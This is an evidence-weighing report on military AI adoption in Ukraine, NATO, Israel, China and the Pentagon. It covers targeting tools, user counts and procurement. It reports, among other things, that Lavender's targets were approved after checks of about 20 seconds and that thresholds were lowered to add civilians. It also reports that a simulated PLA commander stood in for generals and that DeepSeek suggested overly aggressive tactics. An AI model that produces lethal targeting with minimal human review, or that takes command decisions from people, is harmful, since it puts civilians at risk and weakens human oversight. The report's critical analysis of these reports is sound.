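The monthly count of drone hits more than doubled between January and October 2026. A hit means that the drone reached its target, whether or not it destroyed it. Better software could explain the increase, but so could more drones or more units joining the programme that records and rewards hits. The ministry uses the records to compare units and reward the most effective, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The figures are strong evidence that Ukrainian units use Delta every day in combat, but weak evidence of how much it improves their fighting.

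The ministry reported that Delta had become 45 percent faster at delivering target data over three months, but it did not give the actual times. If "faster" refers to speed in the ordinary sense, a report that used to take ten minutes to reach its user would take about seven. The ministry also says AI saves analysts "up to 90%" of the time they spend searching images and video for targets, a best-case figure that covers only the search.

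### Training data, and Palantir's part

The strikes produce a large collection of combat footage, which peacetime armies lack. A vision model learns to recognise a tank from thousands of pictures in which people have marked the tanks. Avengers Labs, a platform from the team that develops Delta, holds about five million marked images of tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and drones, most of them from Delta.

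Ukraine now shares this material with allies. Britain signed an access agreement in August 2026, and 12 of the 92 British defence companies that applied got access. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Denmark's armed forces reached a similar agreement in November. The images should help models recognise Russian equipment, but models trained on the fields of eastern Ukraine may do worse in an Arctic forest.

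Palantir's role in Ukraine is much harder to document. El Español's *Europa busca su propio Palantir para reducir la dependencia del software militar* (2026) mentions that Ukraine uses the company's software, but not which headquarters use it or for what. When the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine possible Russian targets in 2022, Palantir's Maven Smart System (MSS) was on the American side. Delta belongs to the Ukrainian state.

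### NATO buys a finished system

NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which buys and runs the alliance's computer systems, announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Palantir's MSS (Grosswald's *NATO ACCS Air Defence Network*). The purchase took about six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the alliance's transformation command, said that buying a product already in American use was the quickest way to meet urgent needs, and that Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver in time (The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*).

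Most users of NATO's version, MSS NATO, work in Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. The command's top headquarters is SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium. A team of eight called Task Force Maven, led by Colonel Arnel David of the US Army, introduced the software. David told a conference in June that the team had connected 15 existing NATO systems to it in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

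MSS NATO reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, meaning that it met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's security board separately gave it full accreditation to run on the classified network in real missions as well as exercises. SHAPE announced both on 30 June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) gives the date as August, probably because NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, a training centre, republished the statement on 12 August as *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

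Like the American version, MSS NATO puts data from many sources on one map. It can work with various AI models, including models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. NATO staff can build their own applications on it, and had made about 50 by the end of June.

The data belongs to 32 governments that set different conditions on how NATO may use it, and the software has to enforce those conditions. For example, a country might provide a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Previously, staff had to remember the condition. In MSS NATO, the image carries a tag that keeps it off the screens officers use to choose targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gave this example in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. In the same interview, he described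 a more ambitious aim for land warfare, in which machines pass data directly to one another and people step in only when they have to.

### Who the 550 users were

The best-documented test of MSS NATO was Steadfast Deterrence 2026, a nine-day exercise that ended on 13 May. It had an Arctic setting and about 8,000 participants, including staff from all the headquarters of Allied Command Operations. Nearly 550 people used MSS NATO at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, according to the centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026).

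Those 550 were helping to run the exercise. The Joint Warfare Centre designs such exercises, writes the events that headquarters must respond to, and controls the imaginary enemy. Its commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, said that MSS NATO had automated scripting and the enemy's responses. For example, if a headquarters moved ships north, the software could help draft the enemy's next move. This saves a lot of writing, but it's different from helping a commander decide where to send the ships.

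The centre also states that all of Allied Command Operations' headquarters now use MSS NATO to improve their "situational awareness and decision cycle". This claim is more important, but the centre gives less detail to support it. It does not say how many officers at those headquarters used the software, or whether any of them drafted a course of action with it.

David says more than 10,000 people now use MSS NATO, and he expects his team to double in size. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, reports that the system is available to everyone in Allied Command Operations and that NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation.

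### The "frozen middle"

David told Forces News that the admirals, generals and air marshals supported the change. He said the resistance came from the "frozen middle", officers of about his own rank who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". He called that attitude dangerous but understandable.

These officers have some reason to hesitate. A colonel who has briefed generals from slides for fifteen years knows that the slides will open and the generals will understand them. Learning MSS NATO takes time from other work, and because he is not fighting a war, the delay causes no battlefield losses. Colonels also have more influence than their rank suggests, because they run the staff sections that prepare a general's options. Their staff will keep making slides if the colonels ask for them, even if everyone has an MSS account.

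Another objection comes from Phillips, an official on NATO's communications staff, who told AFCEA that people forget the networks and basic services MSS depends on. Phillips also criticised an arrangement that moved data from Ohio to the US European Command and processed it in Pennsylvania. David insists that NATO keeps its data on its own servers in its own data centre. The arrangement may have changed since Phillips spoke, which was before MSS NATO was fully operational, or Phillips may have meant data that originates in the United States.

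### Objections to an American supplier

David and Palantir both say that NATO owns the data and controls every software update. These assurances are meant for European critics as well. If they are true, Palantir cannot read or sell the alliance's secrets. The critics also worry about what would happen if the company or the US government withdrew its support. NATO could keep running its current copy of MSS for a while, but it would struggle to repair or improve software that Palantir's engineers supply.

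This fear has grown because President Trump has repeatedly threatened to leave NATO, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. Karp has an obvious interest in the matter, but Vandier's remark about the lack of competitors supports part of his case.

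Germany has gone furthest in refusing MSS for its own forces. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the military's cyber command, ruled out buying it for now. By September his staff were examining 30 other tools, most of them German, and he hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. In November Reuters reported a shortlist without Palantir. InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026) summarizes what a source told the agency: none of the candidates equalled the American software, but they would keep Germany in control of its data and meet about 80 percent of its needs within a year. Whether that is enough depends on what is missing, since an army can more easily do without a convenient display than without the capacity to handle a large war.

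One German candidate to replace MSS is Clarity, which the Munich company Helsing presented in November. It finds enemy forces and positions in large amounts of data and prepares the information for attacks with a suitable weapon, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026). Helsing says it could deliver a first version to the German brigade in Lithuania within months. That brigade would probably fight under NATO headquarters that use MSS, so the two systems would have to exchange data quickly and reliably.

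France is developing its own platform, Arcadia, and tested it during a NATO exercise in June 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, described it as a response to Maven and asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". French officials plan to award some contracts by the end of 2026 and have a version ready for troops by mid-2027.

Arcadia could have become a joint European system, but German officials fear it would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to internal government notes reported in The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Brussels has also refused to fund it as a project of common interest. If each large country insists on its own software, Europe may end up with several systems that each have less money and fewer users than MSS.

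The Netherlands uses some Palantir products but plans to move to European software within two years. Switzerland has rejected the company's bids at least nine times over security concerns, and Denmark is looking for local alternatives, according to Euronews (2026).

Britain's defence ministry has had a partnership with Palantir since September 2025 and plans a "digital targeting web" to connect its sensors and weapons. But a parliamentary report called the government's dependence on the company's programs an "unacceptable point of weakness".

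### Delta as an export

Ukraine's Delta situational awareness system offers European armies a tested alternative to American software. German troops tried it in drone exercises, Safronov (2026) reports in *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*. In November 2026 the German and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a letter of intent to use and develop it together. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026), Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data, and the two governments still have to agree on the practical and legal terms.

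Ukraine plans to go beyond selling licences for Delta by giving partner countries access to its source code, according to Serhii Zahriichuk, the chief technology officer of the centre that develops it. Partners would also receive updates and add their own features. This would ease the fear of losing a supplier, because a country that has the code can repair it. Ukrainian companies are to get access first, and foreign partners in 2027. Zahriichuk expects the foreign partners to test Delta at first, not to depend on it in operations (Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system*).

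Delta should be able to connect to other armies' systems. In 2023 it proved compatible with 15 systems from ten countries, and in 2024 it exchanged data with the software that directs Poland's howitzers. NATO had not adopted Delta when its transformation command told Janes that the system might be useful for planning joint operations (Rozouvan, in *Ukraine's Delta battlespace management system may be used in NATO joint planning*).

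### How far each system has gone

Delta's developers usually started from a problem that soldiers already had, such as friendly drones jamming each other. Soldiers were therefore willing to try the result, and a bad feature would soon annoy those under fire. This approach also left Ukraine with overlapping programs, and the official order to use Delta at every level came years after units had begun using it. NATO bought a platform first, connected it, obtained accreditation, and is now trying to persuade officers to change how they work. The alliance quickly got a mature product with one set of rules for 32 countries, but it has to build demand that already existed in Ukraine because of the war.

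| Tool | Main users | Task | Stage the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delta's map | All levels, from soldiers to senior commanders | Shared picture | Used, and probably relied on in some units |
| Mission Control | Drone crews | Scheduling flights | Used, and probably relied on |
| Vezha | Drone crews, artillery units and command posts | Watching live video together | Used |
| Avengers | Analysts; level of command not specified | Finding equipment in video | Used |
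| Kropyva | Mainly artillery units | Managing the battle | Used |
| MSS NATO | Headquarters of Allied Command Operations | Shared picture, targeting, running exercises | Used, according to NATO |
| Clarity | Offered to a German brigade | Analysing threats, preparing attacks | Announced |
| Arcadia | French forces, in a NATO exercise | Command, as an alternative to MSS | Announced, with one test |

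Ukrainian forces rely on Delta more than NATO headquarters rely on MSS NATO. They use Delta in combat every day, and CSIS found that some units had organised all their communication around its messaging service. Drone crews would find it hard to coordinate more than 100,000 flights a month by telephone. But neither the ministry nor CSIS describes what units did when Delta stopped working, which would be the best evidence of reliance. MSS NATO is accredited and accessible, and officials say that every headquarters in Allied Command Operations uses it. Those headquarters do not yet rely on it, because the colonels David wants to persuade to use it can still do their jobs with PowerPoint.

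The AI in MSS NATO could come closer to senior decisions than the AI in Delta. The AI features that Ukraine has described in Delta find equipment in video and help people use the software. MSS NATO provides language models to the headquarters that would plan a war for the whole alliance, where a summary or list of options written with them could reach the generals who advise governments. NATO has not published an example of a staff using the models this way.

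## What leaks and tenders show about Israel and China

Israel and China publish no user counts for their military AI. Neither reports every month on what its soldiers do with it, as Ukraine does for Delta, or announces contracts the way the Pentagon does. Outsiders have to rely on witnesses, leaked papers, purchase notices and research articles to work out what the two armies use.

An officer who worked with a tool can describe how people treated it in practice. But he saw one unit for a limited time, and if the journalist withholds his name, readers cannot judge his position or motives. Leaked company papers are good evidence of quantities, such as how much data a customer stored, but they rarely show what the customer did with it. A tender shows that an office wanted something, and an award notice shows that a supplier won the job. Neither proves that the supplier delivered or that anyone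 used the result. A research article shows what its authors tried, often in a simulation they built themselves.

Most of the evidence about Israel comes from witnesses and leaks, so the public knows more about what Israeli officers did with their tools than about what they want. The evidence about China comes mostly from tenders and articles, which show more about what Chinese officers want than about what they have done.

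### Gospel and the supply of targets

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", combines data from separate intelligence databases and suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirms this in its own account, IDF (2024), updated in October 2026. The IDF first used Habsora in an operation in 2021.

Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that the AI-based system produced 100 new targets a day in that operation, while the army had sometimes produced 50 a year in the past. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine quotes him in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation for which it interviewed seven current and former intelligence staff. The army had also created a targeting division with hundreds of soldiers in 2019, so software does not explain the whole increase.

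In the first 35 days of the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israel struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 campaign. Intelligence sources told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets with military value after a few weeks or less. If they are right, a shortage of targets used to limit how long an intense air campaign could last, and Habsora helped remove that limit.

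The army had also broadened its definition of a target. Of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days, it classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category that +972's sources said covered high-rises and public buildings. A broader definition lengthens a target list with or without AI, and nobody has published figures that separate its effect from that of AI.

### Lavender

Lavender identifies people, rather than buildings, as potential targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) bases its description on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their communication patterns, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person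 became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without checking the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, long enough to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

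If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The true number could be higher, because the sample tested the list at only one moment. The same officer said that on days without enough targets, his unit lowered the threshold, which added police officers and civil defence staff. Checking a target's sex could not catch a typical mistake, such as targeting a militant's brother who now had his phone.

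The best-known figures come from different numbers of sources. Four of the officers gave the total of 37,000. Two said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The 20-second figure comes from one man describing his own work.

### What the army denies

The IDF told the Guardian, which had received the same testimony, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people whom forces may attack. The army's rules require an analyst to examine each target independently, an intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander to decide on the strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, adds that military lawyers must approve every target, even when there are hundreds in a day.

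The army's rules and the officers' testimony could both be accurate, because the rules require an independent examination and the officers describe how little some of their colleagues did to meet that requirement. Records of how long reviews took and how many suggestions analysts rejected would settle the matter, but the army has not published them.

The army's statement to the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system of that kind, which ranks people by their likeness to known militants. He said it had found Hamas missile commanders in 2021. He stressed that people make the final decisions, and he may not have been talking about Lavender.

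The two sides agree that both tools exist, that analysts used them in Gaza, and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about how much those people checked and how many civilian deaths commanders accepted. *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט* (בן קימון, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that a film in September 2026 revived the claim that commanders approved strikes expected to kill hundreds, which the army firmly rejects. Some of +972's sources had said "hundreds" in 2023, while its 2024 sources said "more than 100" for a strike on a single senior commander.

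### A language model trained on phone calls

Unit 8200 has also built a large language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, and OpenAI had refused to let the unit install the company's model on a closed network. After October 2023, reservists who worked for technology companies supplied the expertise the unit lacked.

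Three security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader had discussed it at a conference. Unit 8200 was still training it in the second half of 2024. The sources expected officers to use it for questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. It is not publicly known whether anyone now uses it this way.

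Smaller language models were already transcribing calls and translating them into Hebrew. Sources said that commanders in the West Bank could therefore read raw intelligence and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or asking Unit 8200's language centres. This lets a commander do part of the analyst's job, but it removes a specialist who might have recognised a joke or a figure of speech.

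### American cloud services

The Associated Press obtained internal company figures on the Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models. Fortune (2025) reports that this use was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack, and that by July the army had more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers. The first figure shows rapid growth, but the scale of use is hard to judge without the starting amount, and the figure doesn't show which tasks the army used the models for.

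Microsoft said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology was used to target or harm people in Gaza. That August, the Guardian, citing leaked company documents and 11 sources, reported that Unit 8200 kept a huge archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped to prepare airstrikes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

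Unit 8200 seems to have prepared for the withdrawal. According to Lawfare, unnamed military officials said the unit had backed up the data beforehand and suffered no damage. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to move the archive to Amazon. These sources had reason to play down the loss. Even if they were right, the episode shows only that the unit could change suppliers, much as the Pentagon did when it dropped Claude.

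### From the analyst to the cabinet

These tools are all used near the bottom of the chain of command. The cloud stores the calls, small models translate them, and Habsora and Lavender flag a building or a person for an analyst. The analyst's proposal goes to an intelligence officer and then to an operational commander. No published testimony describes a tool's output reaching the cabinet.

Commanders made the more important decisions. According to +972's sources, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, and then found that its staff could not identify tens of thousands of people by hand. Senior officers also set the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and one directive could permit attacks on thousands of targets already on file. On this account, AI made the wider bombing possible but did not prompt the decision to widen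 it.

In September 2026 the Israeli army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said he had signed an order creating a new branch for AI and robotics, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ЦАХАЛ создает войска искусственного интеллекта и роботов* (2026).

### What the Chinese army asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post many of their smaller purchases online. A CSET study of September 2025 collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*. State-owned companies and defence research institutes are still the main suppliers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the study, but many newcomers now win contracts too.

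*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 requests, rather than awards, from the same two years. Some concern senior decisions. PLA offices wanted software that would read news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad. At least one wanted to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events. Others wanted to find ships and submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan.

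The PLA hopes such tools will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, which is an unusual motive for buying them. This could make the tools riskier, because an officer whose superiors doubt his judgment may hesitate to overrule software they gave him.

Most of the requests are for small sums and short projects, often of three to six months, which suggests prototypes. The PLA published them largely to attract companies that had not worked for it before, and none are classified, so the sample is skewed and probably omits the main command systems. The notices have since gone offline, which makes the study hard to check. The two studies counted different documents, so their totals of 2,857 awards and 9,000 requests cannot be used to calculate what share of projects went ahead.

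### DeepSeek in the tenders

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its language models for anyone to download. An army can run such a model on its own closed network without asking the developer, so the PLA is unlikely to have a dispute over terms of use like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day, or some 4.5 million over that period. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters saw a dozen tenders for DeepSeek-based tools and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Reuters could not verify all the documents Jamestown found.

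In August 2025 one PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, answering questions, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Another request was for software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, quotes both requests and acknowledges that such documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. But it also says the PLA "is deploying" these models, which a request does not prove. The article argues for tighter limits on chip exports, and that case is stronger if the PLA already uses the models.

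Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown identified. One of the biggest winners, 100 Trust, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, but these are for AI hardware, and a computer that can run DeepSeek may end up in a headquarters or a laboratory. The clearest account of actual use comes from a senior aircraft designer, who said his team used DeepSeek in aeronautical research but did not mention military command.

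### Simulated commanders

In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a team at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built a virtual commander that worked only inside computer war games. It made the top-level decisions for its side in place of senior officers, who are rarely available for long series of simulations. The researchers could adjust its personality, and they limited its memory to resemble a human's.

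The experiment is evidence that the PLA is willing to study machine command at a level where the Pentagon speaks only of assistance. But software that stands in for a general in an exercise may never be used to advise a real one. Like the software that plays the enemy in NATO's exercises, it lets the staff practise more often.

In papers that Jamestown reviewed, other Chinese researchers acknowledged faults in language models used in this role. They reported that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively, while a larger one was too big for small unmanned vehicles. They also noted that some tests used too few samples to support firm conclusions.

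### How the PLA's newspaper describes Maven

On 12 October 2026 the PLA's newspaper published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (中国军网), an analysis of the Maven Smart System by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin. They write that Maven has passed the stage of "technology demonstration" and become permanent infrastructure for joint command. As proof they cite the Pentagon's order of March 2026, but that order only set a deadline.

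They also credit Maven with more than the American evidence supports. According to the article, Maven generates operational plans, distinguished military from civilian targets in the raid on Venezuela, and cut the time between finding and striking a target to minutes in Iran. They attribute the wartime examples to foreign media, whose reports rely largely on anonymous sources. A Chinese officer who reads the article could conclude that American commanders already let software draft their plans and that the PLA must catch up.

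Alongside their praise, Zhang and Li list weaknesses an opponent could exploit: jamming, camouflage and decoys reduce the system's accuracy, too much output can overwhelm commanders, and storing secret data in one place makes it vulnerable. A newspaper article is weak evidence of what Chinese planners privately believe, since it may be meant to justify more spending at home, but it shows what the PLA tells its own officers about American adoption.

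### Grading the two countries

The table applies the six stages of adoption to each case. A tender alone counts only as "announced" because no supplier has yet agreed to anything.

| Tool | Stage the evidence supports | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habsora (Gospel) | Used | High: the army confirms it |
| Lavender | Used; relied on in the first weeks of the war, if the officers are right | High for use, moderate for reliance |
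| Israel's smaller language models | Used | Moderate: anonymous sources |
| Unit 8200's large language model | Announced; in training in late 2024 | High that it exists, low on its present state |
| Microsoft's cloud in Unit 8200 | Used, then partly withdrawn | High |
| DeepSeek tools for the PLA | Contracted in some cases | Moderate for contracts, low for any use in command |
| PLA software to forecast events and help commanders plan | Announced | High that the PLA wants it, very low on delivery |
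| The PLA's virtual commander | Laboratory trial, outside the scale | Moderate that it ran, no evidence of use in a headquarters |

The low grades for China are based on what outsiders can see. From abroad, a PLA command that had relied on a planning tool for a year could look the same as one that had never installed it.

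## Having access and using the tools every day

The Pentagon, unlike the Chinese army, publishes user counts for its AI tools, but officials rarely define "user". The word can mean someone who has an account, has logged in once, used the tool this week, or would finish their work late without it.

### The launch of GenAI.mil

The largest user counts come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for language models on its unclassified network. On 9 December 2025, a pop-up appeared on government computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". People in one senior Army official's office wondered whether they had been hacked, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and make the portal part of their work immediately. His email, quoted by the U.S. Department of War, said it was already on everyone's desktop.

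At first the portal offered only a government version of Google's Gemini, with other models to follow (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok went live on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The department had also planned to add Claude until its dispute with Anthropic. The military's version of ChatGPT supports unclassified work that involves many documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

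Staff do most war planning on classified networks, so GenAI.mil's numbers are poor evidence about it. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the portal, made a similar distinction in June when he said he was talking about the average employee, not "the warfighters in Central Command".

### 1.7 million, half a million or two million

| Date in 2026 | Official count | What officials said it was |
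| --- | --- | --- |
| Early February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| 23 June | More than 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the portal |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" the portal |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who seem to use AI "pretty much every day" |
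| 23 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

The September figures from James Mazol, Michael's deputy, are the most useful because he distinguished "power users" from everyone who had used GenAI.mil. By his count, Harper reported, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, or 57 percent, had used it. About half a million, or 17 percent, were power users. He introduced the half-million figure with "I would say", so it is probably an estimate.

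Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day is hard to accept. The figure, reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), is three times the one Mazol gave later. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that by late May the portal had processed 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users. That is 44 prompts each in more than five months, or about two a week for somebody who joined at the start. It is also roughly 500,000 prompts per working day, while 1.5 million daily users would send at least 1.5 million. Michael was almost certainly describing everyone who had ever logged in, which is what the department's release counted eleven days later (CDAO, 2026).

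Use varies widely from person to person. For example, the 57 million prompts could come from 300,000 regular users who sent 150 each and a million occasional users who sent 12 each. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is believable if use grew after the spring, because people who use a chatbot every day usually send it several prompts a day.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the two-million figure to a top Pentagon official the day after Mazol spoke. That weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, so at least one of the numbers is out of date or counts something else. Mazol's total may have been old, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number in early July. If the total kept growing at its February to July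 pace of about 120,000 a month, it would have reached two million in September.

That resolves only half of the contradiction, because nearly everyone who had ever tried the portal would still have had to return in the same week. The two million was more likely a count of visits, a count that included each person once for every model they opened, or the portal's running total as of that week. These are all guesses, and until the department publishes its definition, the figure is not evidence that the portal had two million weekly users.

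### Eighty thousand earlier users

Officials often compare these totals with about 80,000 earlier users of generative AI. Mazol dates that number to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, while Michael dates it to December 2025. The later date is very hard to reconcile with what the department had already published about its older chatbots.

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the unclassified network, in June 2024. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end of 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

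The Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, had 75,000 users in August 2025, according to Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. Ask Sage, a commercial platform, had more than 100,000, according to *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*, but that figure comes from the new owner and includes government customers outside the military. Many people probably used several of these tools, so the counts cannot be added together.

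The 80,000 figure could still be right if it referred to people who used AI regularly. In that case, officials should compare it with the half a million near-daily users, not with everyone who has ever logged in.

| Comparison | Before GenAI.mil | September 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one officials make | 80,000 | 1.7 million | 21 times |
| People who have ever used the tool | 700,000, on NIPRGPT alone | 1.7 million | 2.4 times |
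| Regular users, if the 80,000 were regular | 80,000 | 500,000 | 6 times |

Some of the portal's growth also came from closing other tools. The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT on 31 December and told its users to move to GenAI.mil or another approved system. The Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory for its users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In June the CDAO moved Gamechanger, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the portal. Counts of AI users may therefore now include officers who visit the portal only to look up a travel regulation.

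The Army kept CamoGPT for research. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reports that thousands of people use it daily, a small part of the 75,000. Comanse writes that it also runs on the secret network, using freely available models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. So classified networks had other language models besides Claude, the first frontier model there. Scientific American's account implied that Claude was the only one.

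### Whether MSS doubles every six months

Growth in the use of the Maven Smart System (MSS) matters more for military decisions because staff use it on classified networks. CSIS reports that, according to Palantir, the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, a base of 20,000 users in May 2025 would grow to 20,000 × 2^(*m*/6) after *m* months.

| Date | Months | Predicted users | Officials' count |
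| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 0 | 20,000 | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | 8 | 50,000 | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | 16 | 127,000 | More than 100,000 |

The claim fits the January figure almost exactly. If the September number was just above 100,000, the latest doubling took eight months instead of six. But "more than 100,000" could also mean 127,000.

The starting number is less certain than the arithmetic, so the good fit may be partly luck. The number comes from Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, which produces Maven's vision models. Breaking Defense quotes him describing "NGA Maven", whose active users worked through more than 35 software tools. CSIS treats his figure as a count of MSS users, while DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reports it as a count of Maven users. Mazol's later counts are for the Palantir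 platform, and he did not say whether they include people who have an account but rarely use it.

Token counts give some idea of how intensively people use MSS. A token is the unit in which language models process text, about three quarters of a word. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that users went through 20 billion tokens a day during the 38-day air campaign in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said in a lawsuit over a Mississippi data centre that MSS users process nearly two billion a day on the top secret network (C4ISRNET (2026)). Stanley's figure shows that language models run in the top secret version of MSS, but not which ones.

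The token totals are good evidence of heavy use during the war and afterwards, but they don't show how many officers were using the tools. A model has to process every document a user gives it, so 30,000 requests about hundred-page reports would use two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words. An agent that rereads the same files every hour could reach that total with very few people.

### What users say

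The first reactions to GenAI.mil were mixed. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that the portal had helped him write his company's standing procedures and had covered points he had not considered. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans from it, though they lacked the Army's proper terms. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use it until somebody explained which tasks it was for. People mostly described using it for administrative work, such as awards, emails and performance reviews, but some had also used it to write orders.

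Experienced users had different complaints. One defense official said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT. The official also warned that Gemini drew on stored web pages unless the user switched that setting off. An officer who didn't know about the setting might ask about a foreign army's tanks and get an answer from a website his own intelligence staff would never use.

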